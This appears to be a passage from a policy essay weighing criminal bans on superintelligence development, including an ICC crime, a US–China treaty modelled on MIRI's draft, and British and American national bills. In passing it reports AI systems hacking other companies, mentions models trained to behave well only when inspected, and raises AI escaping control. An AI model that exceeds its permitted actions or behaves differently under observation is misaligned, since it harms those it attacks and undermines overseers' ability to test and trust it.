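The best argument for an AI risk crime is that only legislators could repeal it, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever a rival overtakes it. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the leading developers to their earlier promises, and say that none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

A crime would also apply to every developer in the country at once. Suppose the heads of two companies would both prefer to stop, but each expects the other to carry on. A law that threatens both with prison would let each stop without losing the market to the other, provided each believes the other will obey. Miotti similarly argues that even if a scientist learned to control superintelligence, only government intervention could stop another company from rushing ahead without the solution.

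Stigma might be more effective in AI than in mining. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who could easily find other work and may not want a job that the law treats as a grave crime. The idea of a ban also has a large following already. *From Slaves to Synths?* reports that some 68,000 people had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. But there is no direct evidence that a criminal label would make researchers leave, and many of them presumably believe that their own employer is more careful than its competitors.

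An international proposal could also help people trying to pass national laws. Sobel makes a modest version of this argument for his British bill, writing that it will "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Belgium and Croatia took up the word "ecocide" after the campaign had made it familiar, which is some evidence that legislation spreads. But Belgium's law required actual damage, and an AI law with the same requirement would be nearly useless because it would punish people only after a catastrophe.

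Finally, criminal liability might make companies study the risks more carefully. Stop Ecocide International expects decision-makers to research dangers better and adopt safety measures to avoid prosecution. Whether they do depends on how the law is drafted. The broad definition of recklessness in ControlAI's draft bill would help, because companies would face less legal risk if they looked for dangers than if they ignored them.

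### Hidden incidents and moving abroad

McKinnon's worry that a new crime would lead people to hide the danger is a serious one for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had hacked other companies, and outsiders might know much less if admitting this could have sent someone to prison.

ControlAI's draft tries to deal with this, but its low penalties for concealment work against it. Building superintelligence carries a sentence of up to life, while giving the authorities false information or destroying records carries at most two years. An executive who had already committed the main offence would therefore risk little more by covering it up.

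The other provisions are better. Someone who reported another person's offence before coming under investigation could get a lighter penalty. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, test its AI systems and forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to behave well only for inspectors. These measures answer much of the objection in national law, but the ICC has no inspectors who could do the same.

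A second objection is that companies would move abroad. Renting foreign servers would not be enough to avoid the British offences, which cover work if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A London company would also have to move many of its engineers and managers. But the world would be no safer if they then built the same system in California.

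The objection that companies would move abroad is much weaker against an American ban, because few other countries have enough chips and electricity to replace American data centres. Countries could also make moving less profitable. Under eva b's proposal, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. A company that moved to escape the ban would then struggle to buy chips and would lose customers.

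### Party politics and the alternatives

Pearce thought AI safety had been relatively effective at staying out of domestic party politics. A ban with prison sentences could draw it in. Axios called Sanders, one of the best-known figures on the American left, the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. A week later, *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on the conservative website Townhall, called a ban unwise and recommended regulation and security instead.

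The evidence of division is mixed, however. The Americans who called for a ban in 2025 included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as Miotti notes. In Britain the letter supporting Sobel's bill had signatories from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, according to Stan. A ban evidently appeals to people across the political spectrum. But the American criminal bill has so far had backing only from the left, and a single Republican sponsor would probably help it more than another hundred signatures from that side.

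Critics can also argue that campaigners should spend their time on licences, audits and civil liability. The research on corporate crime partly supports them, since it found better evidence for inspections and combined measures than for punishment alone. Some reforms would also be easier to win. Browne points out that Britain's AI Security Institute can test companies' models only if the companies consent. The British government is already considering narrower measures than a ban, so a campaign for compulsory testing might succeed while Sobel's bill waited for debating time.

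How much this matters depends on the kind of crime. ControlAI's bill would also require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, and developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data, so its supporters are campaigning for regulation and a crime together. Advocates of an ICC crime would have to run a separate campaign for any regulation they wanted, and the lawyers and diplomats they needed for the ICC campaign would be little help with it.

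On balance, these objections are good reasons not to campaign for criminalisation alone. They are weaker against a national law that combines criminal penalties with inspections and protects people who report accidents.

### Three ways to make it a crime

| Version | What it would take from the ecocide method | Who supports something similar | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ICC crime | Nearly everything, including a name, a panel and small sponsor states | McKinnon, as a moral argument | States are unlikely to agree, and the court cannot reach most developers |
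| A separate treaty that requires national offences | A ready text and a coalition of states | MIRI and Miotti, who want a treaty but do not focus on criminal offences | The treaty may fail without the United States and China |
| National criminal law first | Legislators' endorsements and a text that other countries can copy | ControlAI, Sobel, Sanders and Casar | Developers can move, and a broad offence may cover existing AI |

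An ICC crime would follow the ecocide campaign most closely, but it is the least promising of the three options. Mackintosh (2021) and her co-authors dated the last new international crime to the aftermath of the Second World War. States have since refined the list, but ecocide would be the first real addition. An AI risk crime would have to wait behind ecocide and aggression at a court that is struggling to survive American sanctions, and Pearce doubts that states would agree to it.

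No campaign group seems to be pursuing this version. AI safety groups could sensibly leave lobbying at the ICC to Stop Ecocide for now. If the court's member states adopted ecocide with its endangerment element intact, a later AI proposal would have a precedent, and if they rejected or weakened it, AI campaigners would have learned this while spending very little time or money.

A separate treaty could start with the countries that matter most. MIRI designed its draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their largest systems, and only later agree on verifiable limits. Under the finished agreement, companies would have to put any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.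 Inspectors from both countries would have to approve large training runs.

The summary of MIRI's draft does not mention a criminal offence, but one would fit easily. Each country would have to create or empower an agency to enforce the restrictions on research. The version on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It obliges each country to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Drafters could add a clause requiring each country to punish violations, as the landmine and cluster munitions treaties do.

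The ecocide method would help more with a treaty that began among smaller states, which is roughly what eva b proposes. Vanuatu could offer other governments only moral standing and a good text, whereas a group of middle powers could refuse to sell AI hardware or buy AI services. If the Netherlands joined, the group would include the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The group would also face American retaliation, and members might drop out once the restrictions cost them money.

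Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear weapons. Miotti notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945, although this probably owes as much to fear of retaliation as to the treaty against their spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full draft, acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for weapons that their owners can choose not to use, but it would be a terrible one for superintelligence if a single system could escape control. MIRI's draft therefore lets only members own chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and permits attacks on facilities as a last resort.

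*International criminal law and the future of humanity* calls for an omnicide convention, which would be a purely criminal treaty but would not cover reckless developers. New criminal treaties take a long time even when the subject is familiar. In October 2026, Sadat and Radhakrishnan told supporters of a convention on crimes against humanity, in *Hope*, that they would have to redouble their efforts to make it strong and effective.

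Campaigners can put pressure on governments before there is a treaty. Druzin and colleagues suggest that campaigners bring complaints to existing human rights tribunals to test whether states must act on extinction risk. A favourable ruling could give a hesitant government a reason to support a treaty.

Starting with national criminal law would be quickest. ControlAI's bill would come into force three months after royal assent, and Britain already has the police, prosecutors and courts to enforce it. American legislation would matter even more, because one act of Congress could cover more of the leading developers than an ICC amendment would, even if every ICC member ratified it.

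National law can also support the international campaign. Under ControlAI's draft bill, the home secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban and convene or co-host an international meeting of ministers at least every six months. Stop Ecocide had to persuade Vanuatu to take on its cause, whereas the bill would legally require the British government to find partners. A reluctant government could hold the meetings and achieve nothing, but it would have to report to parliament every year on what it had done.

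But the British government opposes the bill, and Reason's criticism of the American one shows how easily a national offence could outlaw AI that people already use. AI safety advocates could follow the ecocide campaign by convening a panel of criminal lawyers from several countries, advised by AI scientists, to write a narrower offence that legislators in any country could introduce, and to explain what each element means. If the panel worked as fast as the ecocide panel, it could finish before the British prime minister hosts the G20 in 2027.
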